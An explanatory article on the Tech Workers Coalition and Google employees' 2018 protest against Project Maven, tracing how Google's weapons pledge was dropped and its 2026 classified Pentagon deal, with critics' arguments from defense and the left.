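# The Tech Workers Coalition and military AI: what worker protest achieved, and its critics

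## The Tech Workers Coalition, Project Maven and what Google conceded in 2018

The Tech Workers Coalition (TWC) is an all-volunteer network that organizes people who work in and around the technology industry, from programmers to cafeteria staff. It began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014. In the spring of 2018 it supported Google employees who wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to pick out objects in drone footage. On June 1, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later it published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons.

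Writers on AI ethics still use the episode as an example of worker leverage, the power of employees to change a company's decision because it would lose staff, work or reputation by ignoring them. Google has since taken back much of what it gave. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, as TechRadar reported, and by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it had agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The protest's worth depends on what Google conceded in 2018 and whose pressure led it to do so, details that short retellings tend to skip.

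### The coalition

*The Beginnings of TWC*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *Against Tech Oligarchy* by longtime members Tan and Redwine, is the fullest account of how the group started. It names the founders as Rachel Melendes, a contract cafeteria worker at a tech firm who later organized for the service workers' union Unite Here, and Matt Schaefer, a software engineer. The founders settled on two principles. The first was that everyone whose labor sustains the industry is a "tech worker", including content moderators, gig workers and cafeteria staff. The second was that engineers, however well paid, are also workers, with interests that differ from management's.

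TWC first applied these ideas to service jobs. In 2017 cafeteria workers at Facebook, employed by a contractor, were trying to join Unite Here. TWC members, some of them Facebook engineers, passed out flyers, got union organizers onto the campus with guest passes and helped collect union cards. The cafeteria workers unionized that July. The contractor was their legal employer, but TWC had judged that Facebook could decide the matter and would listen to its engineers.

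The group spread from the Bay Area to New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington, Berlin and Bangalore. Its members met for talks and organizing lessons and kept in touch on Slack, where it had about 500 users in late 2017 and, by Tan and Redwine's account, eventually drew thousands. The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity* also dates the group to 2014, though some press reports say 2015, and describes an organization without the structure or hierarchy of a union. *Worker power in the tech industry*, on TWC's own website, says "we are not a union ourselves". The group does not bargain on workers' behalf, and employers don't have to answer its letters. It could influence Google only through the company's employees or its fear of bad publicity.

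### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. The military's 1,100 drones were collecting more imagery than its analysts could comfortably handle. Maven's first job was to automate part of the viewing with software that would find, classify and flag cars, buildings and people in the footage. A human analyst would then decide what they meant. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the Pentagon said that a little over six months after the launch, intelligence analysts were already using the system for strikes against the Islamic State.

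Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, which kept Google's name out of public view. When the contract became public, Google described the work as "for non-offensive uses only" and told employees that it was only providing open-source software, which anyone can download.

That second claim was at best incomplete. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) drew on an internal timeline in which Google's engineers were building detection, classification and limited tracking of objects, refining the user interface, and visiting an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would test the product. This matters for judging the protest because Google could not take back free software, so its engineers' labor was the main thing it could withhold.

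Maven was "non-offensive" in the sense that it fired nothing, but The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a reprint of the New York Times story, reported that some drone crews rely on this kind of image analysis to identify human targets for missiles.

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the Project Maven contract was worth $9 million. A September 2017 email from Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and mentioned $250 million a year as the program grew. Organizers later cited the gap between $9 million and $250 million as proof that management had lied, but this relied on a generous reading of the email. Black's phrase, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could mean Google's expected revenue, as The Intercept took it, or the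 Pentagon's budget for the whole program. The $15 million figure is firmer, and it is enough to show that the figure given to staff was too low.

### The campaign inside Google

Much of what outsiders know about the campaign's inner workings comes from one organizer, who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff in June 2018 under the pseudonym Kim. Kim took part in the campaign and gave the interview in the week of a victory, but press reports confirm the outline of the account.

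Objections began as soon as Google signed. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew of the contract, and a group from several parts of the company, including its AI laboratories Google Brain and DeepMind, raised concerns with Greene and through official channels. Human resources and the ethics compliance staff dismissed these concerns. The group then described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that the work was strictly non-offensive, and many employees challenged her in the comments.

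The people who wrote the post then helped draft an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It drew about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting that day, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice staff had beyond the question period. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied, in effect, that being able to ask was their voice. Kim thought the remark helped the campaign. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day.

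The employees demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They made a business argument as well as a moral one, writing that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their text.

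*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) broke the story in Gizmodo on March 6 and reported that word had spread on an internal mailing list about a week earlier. The New York Times made the letter public on April 4. By Kim's account, an April 12 article in Defense One did the most damage to management's credibility, because it tied Maven to Google's pursuit of a far larger Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). Google's executives held more meetings in response, including three two-hour sessions for the American, European and Asian offices. Kim remembers management getting "hounded" at them. An attendee who spoke to Gizmodo (2018) described a calmer discussion, with speakers on both sides and much talk of how hard it is to write policy on the ethical use of machine learning.

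In mid-May about a dozen employees resigned. Maven prompted the resignations, but Gizmodo found that the employees' grievances also included secretive executives, Google's sponsorship of a conservative conference and its handling of diversity. Reports of the number range from "a handful" in the New York Times to "dozens" in Tarnoff's introduction to the interview, but "about a dozen" is the figure supported by reporting.

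The same week, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons, published an open letter from academics. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, wrote it. They asked Google to end the contract, to forswear military technology and the military use of personal data, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter had nearly 300 signatures by May 15, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* gives a total of 1,179, but that count dates from June 25, after Google had already decided. The signers' standing probably mattered more than their number. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google's cofounder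 Larry Page. Kim says the letter had a "massive effect", particularly on Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud and a Stanford professor.

On May 31 The Intercept published the leaked emails, in which Li had warned colleagues months earlier about how the media would react to Google "secretly building AI weapons". The next day Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Kim had not expected the decision, and some organizers had begun to lose hope.

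The letter stayed open inside the company for months, so counts of its signatures vary. It had more than 3,100 when it became public in April, as BGR reported, and nearly 4,000 in mid-May. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) gives more than 4,000 at the start of June. Tarnoff's introduction to Kim's interview says "nearly five thousand", which is best treated as the organizers' figure. Four thousand was about 4% of the 102,000 full-time employees Google had the following March. The signers included dozens of senior engineers, and many of the company's top AI researchers shared the worry about lethal uses.

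### Who moved Google

The evidence that employee protest drove the decision is about as strong as such evidence gets. Greene reportedly gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion". Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, plausibly argues that engineers of this kind were expensive to replace and could easily find other jobs, so their visible unhappiness threatened hiring and retention even without a strike.

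TWC's part is much harder to see. Its public contribution was a petition on the campaign site Coworker.org, launched on April 19, two weeks after the Google letter. It asked Google to break its contract and urged Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stay out of Pentagon work. Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, found 199 signatures on April 30. The page for *Tech should not be in the business of war* shows the petition closing on June 1 with 332, under the words "we win". Comparing that total with the Google letter's 4,000 is a little unfair, because the petition was meant for people outside Google, but 332 signatures from an entire industry cannot have worried Google's management.

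TWC did not claim to have run the campaign. A week later, its newsletter, *Issue 3*, credited Google employees with the win. In July, TWC organizer Ares Geovanos told a reporter for Broke-Ass Stuart, in *Salesforce Employees Join #TechWontBuildIt Fight*, that workers at the big companies had all organized independently.

The stronger case for TWC rests on its less visible work. Tan and Redwine write that many of the people in these early campaigns were TWC members, and they call the group's influence "crucial, if subtle". At least one member, Tyler Breisacher, worked at Google and helped spread word on issues inside the company before leaving in May 2018, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics*. Tan and Redwine's most concrete example is Tan's own experience at Microsoft. Tan met angry coworkers for the first time on TWC's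 Slack and brought them into an organizing committee. They give no comparable case from Google.

Google's staff also had resources of their own, including thousands of internal mailing lists, a site for making and sharing memes, and a tradition of arguing with executives. In 2017 the engineer Liz Fong-Jones had brought in a labor group to explain employees' legal right to act together. Kim describes local initiatives in Montreal, Dublin and Zurich, none of which is on Tan and Redwine's list of TWC chapters, so the campaign could evidently spread without a chapter nearby. Asked about outside support, Kim mentions TWC's petition in one sentence and says more about the academics.

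Scholarly accounts credit people other than TWC. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts the Maven sequence without mentioning the group. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a paper that credits workers and the media together with moving Google's managers, and says workers leaked first and signed the letter after the press reports. Tarnoff dates the letter to February, before any press report, which would mean the staff took more of the initiative. The two scholarly accounts are only weak evidence against TWC's influence, since a group that worked through its members would seldom appear in a summary of public events.

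Better evidence could settle much of this. It would help to know which of the letter's drafters belonged to TWC, and whether they joined before the autumn of 2017 or through the Maven fight. Dated Slack messages could show whether anyone planned the internal post or the letter there. Comparing signature rates at offices in cities with and without a TWC chapter would test whether its presence made a difference. Records of Google's deliberations would show whether executives ever discussed the outside petition. Until some of this evidence emerges, the reasonable view is that Google employees ran and won the campaign, while TWC gave an unknown number of them encouragement, contacts and a way of thinking about work.

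### The terms of the concession

Google declined to seek another contract after Maven but did not cancel the existing one, so the work could go on for nine more months. Kim noticed this at once and said that Google should cancel immediately and admit a mistake, but the company did neither.

Google responded more fully to the demand for a policy. Its June 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not "design or deploy". The central item was weapons, along with anything else made or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. For anything else with a material risk of harm, it promised only to weigh benefits against risks.

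Directly below, Google said it would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It added that it would actively look for more such work.

Google's pledge was narrower than what the employees' letter had requested. The employees had asked Google to stay away from "warfare technology" altogether and to bind its contractors too, but Google barred only a class of products defined by their principal purpose and left contractors out. The wording may not even have excluded Maven. A company lawyer could argue that the principal purpose of a program that labels objects in video for a human to review is image analysis. A critic would reply that picking out people for analysts who plan strikes does "directly facilitate" injury. The text does not settle the question, and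 Google kept the right to settle it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles. There was no outside reviewer and no role for the employees who had forced the issue.

Even so, the pledge had some value because it was public and specific, and staff could quote it the next time a military contract came up.

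### The JEDI withdrawal

The next contract was JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google announced on October 8, 2018 that it would not bid. TWC credited "sustained" pressure from tech workers, and accounts of that year often describe the withdrawal as a second victory.

The South China Morning Post's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s US$10 billion cloud competition* quotes Google's two reasons for withdrawing. Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI principles, and parts of the contract lay outside its government security certifications. Firstpost's reporting supports the second reason. It said Google had provisional clearance to handle data at the "moderate" level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google was therefore a weak contender for a contract that the Pentagon meant to give to a single company.

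Google's spokesman also said that if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors, Google would have bid for "portions of it". This makes it harder to read the exit as a matter of principle. The ethical reason may still have been sincere, because a split contract would have let Google pick the parts that suited its principles, whereas the sole winner would have had to take everything. But the remark means that Google objected to the terms of this contract and was willing to host military data under others.

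The protest may also have influenced the JEDI withdrawal less directly. In an email of September 2017, Aileen Black had called it "priceless" that the Pentagon was fast-tracking Google's security certification as the Maven deal came together. If that help ended once Google left Maven, the employees contributed to Google's second reason for withdrawing from JEDI as well as its first, but no reporting shows that it did. JEDI is therefore much weaker evidence of worker leverage than Maven, where Google gave up a contract it already held. Black, by then speaking for Google on the withdrawal, said that the company was still seeking Pentagon cloud work and was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to more than one provider, as Edwards (2018) reported two days after the announcement.

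## How Google's concessions were undone, 2019 to 2026

### Maven after Google

Project Maven continued after Google's contract expired in March 2019. Google's algorithms had supported operations in Afghanistan under the contract, and the Maven team kept using them afterward while another firm maintained them, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and stopped its Maven work.

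In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the Maven work and run "some workloads" on Google's commercial cloud. Walker described this as basic computing, without Google's AI services, and said that the internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. He did not specify the workloads or what Google would earn. The plan was compatible with Google's promise, which covered only its own contract, but not with the employees' demand that Google stay out of warfare technology.

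Several companies shared the work on Maven after Google left, so the usual account that Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google is only roughly right. Anduril, a defense startup founded by Palmer Luckey, had won a Maven contract by March 2019, according to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump's Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019). Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. Palantir built the platform that displayed Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. It became the Maven Smart System, now the project's main product.

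More than half of the early software's detections in Somalia were wrong, and special operators there at first disconnected it. By 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. The system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, Vincent (2025) reported for DefenseScoop. That month the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says was ten times what had been possible before Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

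Maven also became much more directly involved in strikes. In 2018 Google could describe its part as labeling objects for a human to review. An operator can now select a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike on one screen. Christopher Donahue, the general who expanded its use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system. The protest took Google's engineers out of the program, which then grew beyond what the employees had objected to.

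### Google's return

Google went back to defense work while the weapons pledge still stood. In December 2022 it won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon contract split with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as recounted in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google had said in 2018 that it would bid for this kind of multi-vendor deal. The pledge did not forbid the contract, since it restricted what Google would build but did not rule out the Pentagon as a customer.

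On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own principles. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead it and work with companies to support national security. The post did not mention the promises it was replacing. When AFP asked about them for *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a spokesperson pointed to the same post. AFP also noted that the change came a few weeks after Sundar Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

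Google replaced the list of banned uses with a promise to weigh whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had already applied a similar test to risky uses outside the list, so weapons and surveillance now fell under the same rule as everything else. Hassabis may have had this in mind when he later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes the remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and says it cannot be true, since Hassabis had just announced the removal. Turner is right, because weighing weapons work case by case is a different policy from ruling it out. Employees also could no longer cite the ban when objecting to a new contract. The new text still mentioned international law and human rights, but only as something for the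 company's due diligence to "align with", wording that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

The post said Google would consider whether a job needed custom research or only "general purpose, widely-available technology", a distinction that hinted at what the company would do next. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its submission had been among the successful ones. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Ethics review at Google grew out of the Maven affair, so the withdrawal is the best evidence that something from 2018 survived, though no report links it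 to employee pressure.

Google's competitors were also moving toward military work. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies that November. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI agreed to classified work at the end of February 2026. By early May Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon listed eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

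### The April 2026 contract

By then the Pentagon was using Google's models widely. A version of Google's Gemini chatbot became available to all defense personnel in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google added agents for unclassified tasks such as summarizing meetings and drafting budgets. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon would also use the models for classified work.

On Monday, April 27, employees sent Pichai a letter asking Google to refuse all classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that more than 600 people signed, from DeepMind and the cloud division among others. Over 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. They argued that because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, Google would be unable to see what the Pentagon asked its models to do, and any limit in the contract would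 rest on trust. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The deal amended an existing contract.

The contract is not public, and most of what outsiders know of its wording comes from a report by The Information, which Reuters summarizes in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The reported terms let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without suitable human control. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

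Lawyers and policy researchers consider these terms very weak. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the "should not" language puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that if a safeguard in the model blocked something lawful that the government wanted to do, Google would have to remove it. "Lawful" is also a low bar for surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Both comparisons rely on partial texts. The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or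 in weapons that operate without human involvement. Google called providing access to its commercial models under standard terms a responsible way to support national security.

Several employees left over the deal. Turner's last day was June 9. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, the director for Android platform security, resigned the same month with a note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", in which he also faulted the company for abandoning its carbon goals. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left in October. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to found a startup (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026), but nothing public ties his departure to the Pentagon.

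### 2018 and 2026 side by side

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' demand | Cancel a running contract and renounce warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
| Signatures | About 4,000 by June 1 | Over 600 on the day Google signed; about 1,000 a week later |
| Time from public letter to decision | About two months | Hours |
| Resignations | About a dozen, before the decision | Several, after the decision |
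| Google's response | No renewal, plus the weapons pledge | Signed, with no binding limits reported |

A single anonymous DeepMind researcher gave Nolan the figure of 1,000. Even if it is right, it is well under 1% of Google's workforce, compared with about 4% in 2018. But the drop overstates the change in opinion. The 2018 letter circulated for months while staff argued about it openly. The researcher said many employees in 2026 didn't know about that year's letter or the deal, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

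The timing of the resignations may matter more than their number. The 2018 resignations came while Google was still deciding, so each one suggested that more would follow. The named departures of 2026 came at least six weeks after the signing, when the company had already accepted that it might lose staff over the deal. Google also had an easier way out in 2018, because it could let a contract expire without breaking it. It has not yet faced that choice with the classified deal.

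The earlier protest still had some effect on the Pentagon, although officials dealt with Google anyway. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some of them were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven, and feared that it might back out again.

### Why employees lost leverage

Fewer protests could explain part of the change. The best count is in Abdalla (2025), *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, which searched a US newspaper archive for stories about Google and Microsoft employees and found 11,859 articles up to March 2025. Two people screened the articles and identified 153 separate worker actions, including lawsuits, leaks, petitions and resignations. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, with 43 actions, while 22 (14%) were antiwar or pro-Palestinian.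 So military work was never the main cause of protest among these employees, even in the years when Google gave way on it.

The count covers only two companies and depends on what newspaper editors chose to print. A petition in 2018 drew coverage partly because it was new. The study also counts what workers did, not whether they succeeded, so its claim that successes have become rarer rests on well-known cases. Abdalla concludes that a more confrontational wing would make the movement more effective, drawing on the judgments of a small group of current and former activists.

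The most common explanation is the job market. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees and made organizing harder. This is plausible for ordinary engineers, who had power in 2018 because they were expensive to replace. But it does not fit AI researchers well. Axios reported that several of Google's top researchers left for competing labs in 2026, so people with those skills could still find work easily and Google had reason to fear losing them.

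Turner's campaign tested this. Turner wanted Dean, whose departure would have badly hurt the Gemini project, to threaten to leave if Google signed. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its court fight with the Pentagon, but Turner guesses from the weak contract that Dean never made the threat. If so, a few people at Google may still have had leverage in 2026 and chosen not to use it.

Laura Nolan told Fortune that Google has since shut down the internal social network where the Maven campaign began, along with many mailing lists. She described this as a lesson management took from Maven. Google may have had other reasons, but employees lost the tools that had made the first campaign possible, so their ignorance about the 2026 deal is unsurprising.

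Employees also had more reason to be afraid. In April 2024 Google fired 28 people after protests in its offices against Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google later fired more people. Two years later a third of the people who signed the letter to Pichai asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web, and an unknown number of others may have been too afraid to sign.

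Abdalla also points to contract clauses that stop a company from withdrawing under pressure from its workers. Project Nimbus is the usual example. Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract's terms would not let the suppliers cut off service because of a boycott. Such a clause would matter a good deal in a dispute like the one over Nimbus, but it explains little about the Pentagon deals. It would not have kept Google in Project Maven, which Google left by declining to renew its contract. The 2026 contract reportedly denies Google a veto over how the Pentagon uses its models, but that is separate from whether Google may leave.

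The presence of rival suppliers explains Maven's survival better than it explains Google's change of mind. Other companies were also ready to take the work in 2018, when Google gave it up. By 2026, however, nearly every large competitor had accepted "any lawful purpose" terms, so Google could present its own deal as normal and a refusal as a business risk.

The Pentagon had made that risk concrete by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it refused the terms, and Google signed two months later. A refusal in 2026 might have endangered Google's other government business, whereas in 2018 the company had given up only one small contract. But the threat came too late to explain the whole reversal. Google had dropped the pledge a year earlier, and it had taken Pentagon cloud work in 2022, before the layoffs and the Nimbus firings. It had wanted this business since at least 2018. The later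 pressures help explain why its employees could no longer stop it, but they came so close together that the evidence doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Two campaigns at Microsoft

The Maven victory may have been unusual from the start, since a similar protest at Microsoft failed. In February 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headsets for Army combat use. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms. Two years later the Army awarded the company a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion. The pressures of the 2020s cannot explain the employees' defeat, which came when the job market was strong and Google's example was less than a year old. Microsoft had long sold to the military and defended doing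 so in public, whereas Google had hidden its contract from its own staff and understated its value.

The other campaign, at Microsoft, won a partial concession in much worse conditions. Employees had been protesting the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, while keeping its other contracts with the Israeli military. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, credited the Guardian's reporting. The employees had kept attention on the issue, but the decision depended on published evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's written ban on using its services for mass surveillance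 of civilians. Google's employees would struggle to repeat this with the classified contract, because its reported terms contain no enforceable rule of that kind and neither the employees nor Google can see how the Pentagon uses the models.

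## Critics from the defense side and from the left

Defense writers and executives have argued since 2018 that Google's employees were wrong to oppose Maven. Critics on the left, some of whom organized similar campaigns, share the employees' aims but doubt that letters to executives can achieve them.

### Leaving the work to others

Gregory Allen, an analyst who had led a study of AI and national security for the US intelligence agencies, responded to the protest in *Nature* in June 2018. The military would need talented researchers, including Google's, to "stay on the right side of ethical lines", Allen wrote in a passage reproduced by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. The United States, Russia and China all expected AI to underlie their future military power, and America's monopoly on older technologies such as stealth aircraft was almost over. This implies that the Pentagon would get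 its AI anyway, and that researchers who refused to help would only lose their influence over it.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the same think tank, asked for less. Scharre told Knight (2018) of MIT Technology Review that researchers should go beyond opting out by explaining their worries to officers and policymakers and helping them understand AI's limits. An engineer can do that without building anything for the Pentagon, so this advice is compatible with the Maven letter.

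Allen was right that the work would go on, since other companies took it over. Whether they were less careful than Google is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison. But Allen's argument leaves out that the protest helped bring about some of the ethical attention Allen expected from cooperation. In early 2019 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group that includes Silicon Valley executives, to recommend ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon hoped this would encourage AI experts to support its programs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use*. However, the Pentagon can revise its principles as easily as Google revised its pledge.

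The 2026 contract also poses a problem for Allen's view. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal, praised by experts in military and surveillance law, that Turner wrote and sent to Demis Hassabis before resigning. It included contract language and oversight mechanisms, but the terms Google reportedly signed contain no enforceable limits. Having a researcher with relevant ideas didn't help, because the executives negotiating the deal chose not to insist on them.

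Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir and an early investor in DeepMind, argued that Google's AI work in China could help a rival military. In *Good for Google, Bad for America*, a New York Times op-ed, Thiel (2019) called AI "a military technology" whose first users would be generals. Google had opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017, the year the Chinese Communist Party added "civil-military fusion" to its constitution. Thiel took that principle to mean that anyone doing research in China must share it with the Chinese army. He found it "shocking" that Google had opened the lab and then dropped Maven.

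Thiel had gone further that July, calling Google "treasonous" and asking the FBI and CIA to investigate. According to *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019), Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin replied that he and President Trump had found no evidence of Google working with the Chinese government or military. Gizmodo objected to Thiel's business interests, a fair complaint because Palantir became Maven's main contractor. Another problem with the op-ed is that Google's executives opened the Beijing lab, and the employees who opposed Maven had not asked them to.

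Foreign Policy's *China’s AI Giants Can’t Say No to the Party* (2018) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. It granted that the United States can seem at a disadvantage when ethics conflict with strategic competition, but argued that open debate about the ethics of technology is a strength of the American system. Maven's later growth suggests that the protest did the Pentagon little lasting harm. The protest may have delayed the program, though it is unknown by how much.

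### Civilian deaths

Supporters of military AI also say that it can save civilian lives, because software that identifies objects more accurately than a tired analyst should lead to fewer strikes on the wrong people. This could be true, but it depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. CSIS estimates that Maven raised the number of targets US forces could strike in a day about tenfold. If commanders used all of that extra capacity, the error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes level. Defenders could answer that some of those strikes replace cruder bombing or shorten the war, and that Maven's poor early results in Somalia are weak evidence about newer software. Settling the question would require error rates from real operations.

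In 2018 the activists put more weight on accountability than on accuracy. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* argued that national and international rules were inadequate for systems "engaged in adjudicating who lives and who dies". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took a middle position. EFF (2018) wrote that companies should "demand real accountability and standards of behavior" from the military agencies that want their help, and worried that Google's Maven work had no public safeguards of this kind. EFF's demand is a sensible answer to the claim about civilian lives. A company that justifies its work by the software's accuracy can ask to see how accurate it is in use, but Google could not check this for itself on a classified network.

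### Who should decide

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, made the democratic argument bluntly in March 2026, shortly after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He warned of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Luckey thought that a defense company should follow the law and elected leaders in deciding whom to work with, whoever is in the White House, and cited Google's exit from Maven as an earlier example of the danger.

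Luckey is right that nobody elected Google's executives or engineers, but refusing to sell a service is different from controlling policy. The Pentagon kept Maven after Google left, and OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to supply the Pentagon soon after its talks with Anthropic broke down. Luckey's argument has more force against a company that is the only possible supplier or could switch off a system mid-operation. Google was neither in 2018, and it let a small contract expire, which any business may do.

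The argument also assumes that the people affected can vote. In its letter, ICRAC objected to Google serving one country's military when its users live all over the world. DeepMind's main office is in London, and most of its employees there presumably can't vote in American elections either.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, suggested that governments could take the decision back with a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Google's researchers could then work on defense without worrying that their AI would be used to kill people, he told Discover in *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. He somewhat overstates what such a treaty would do, because Maven helped people choose targets and would probably have stayed legal. But his suggestion does show why "follow the law" satisfies few protesters, who think the law permits too much.

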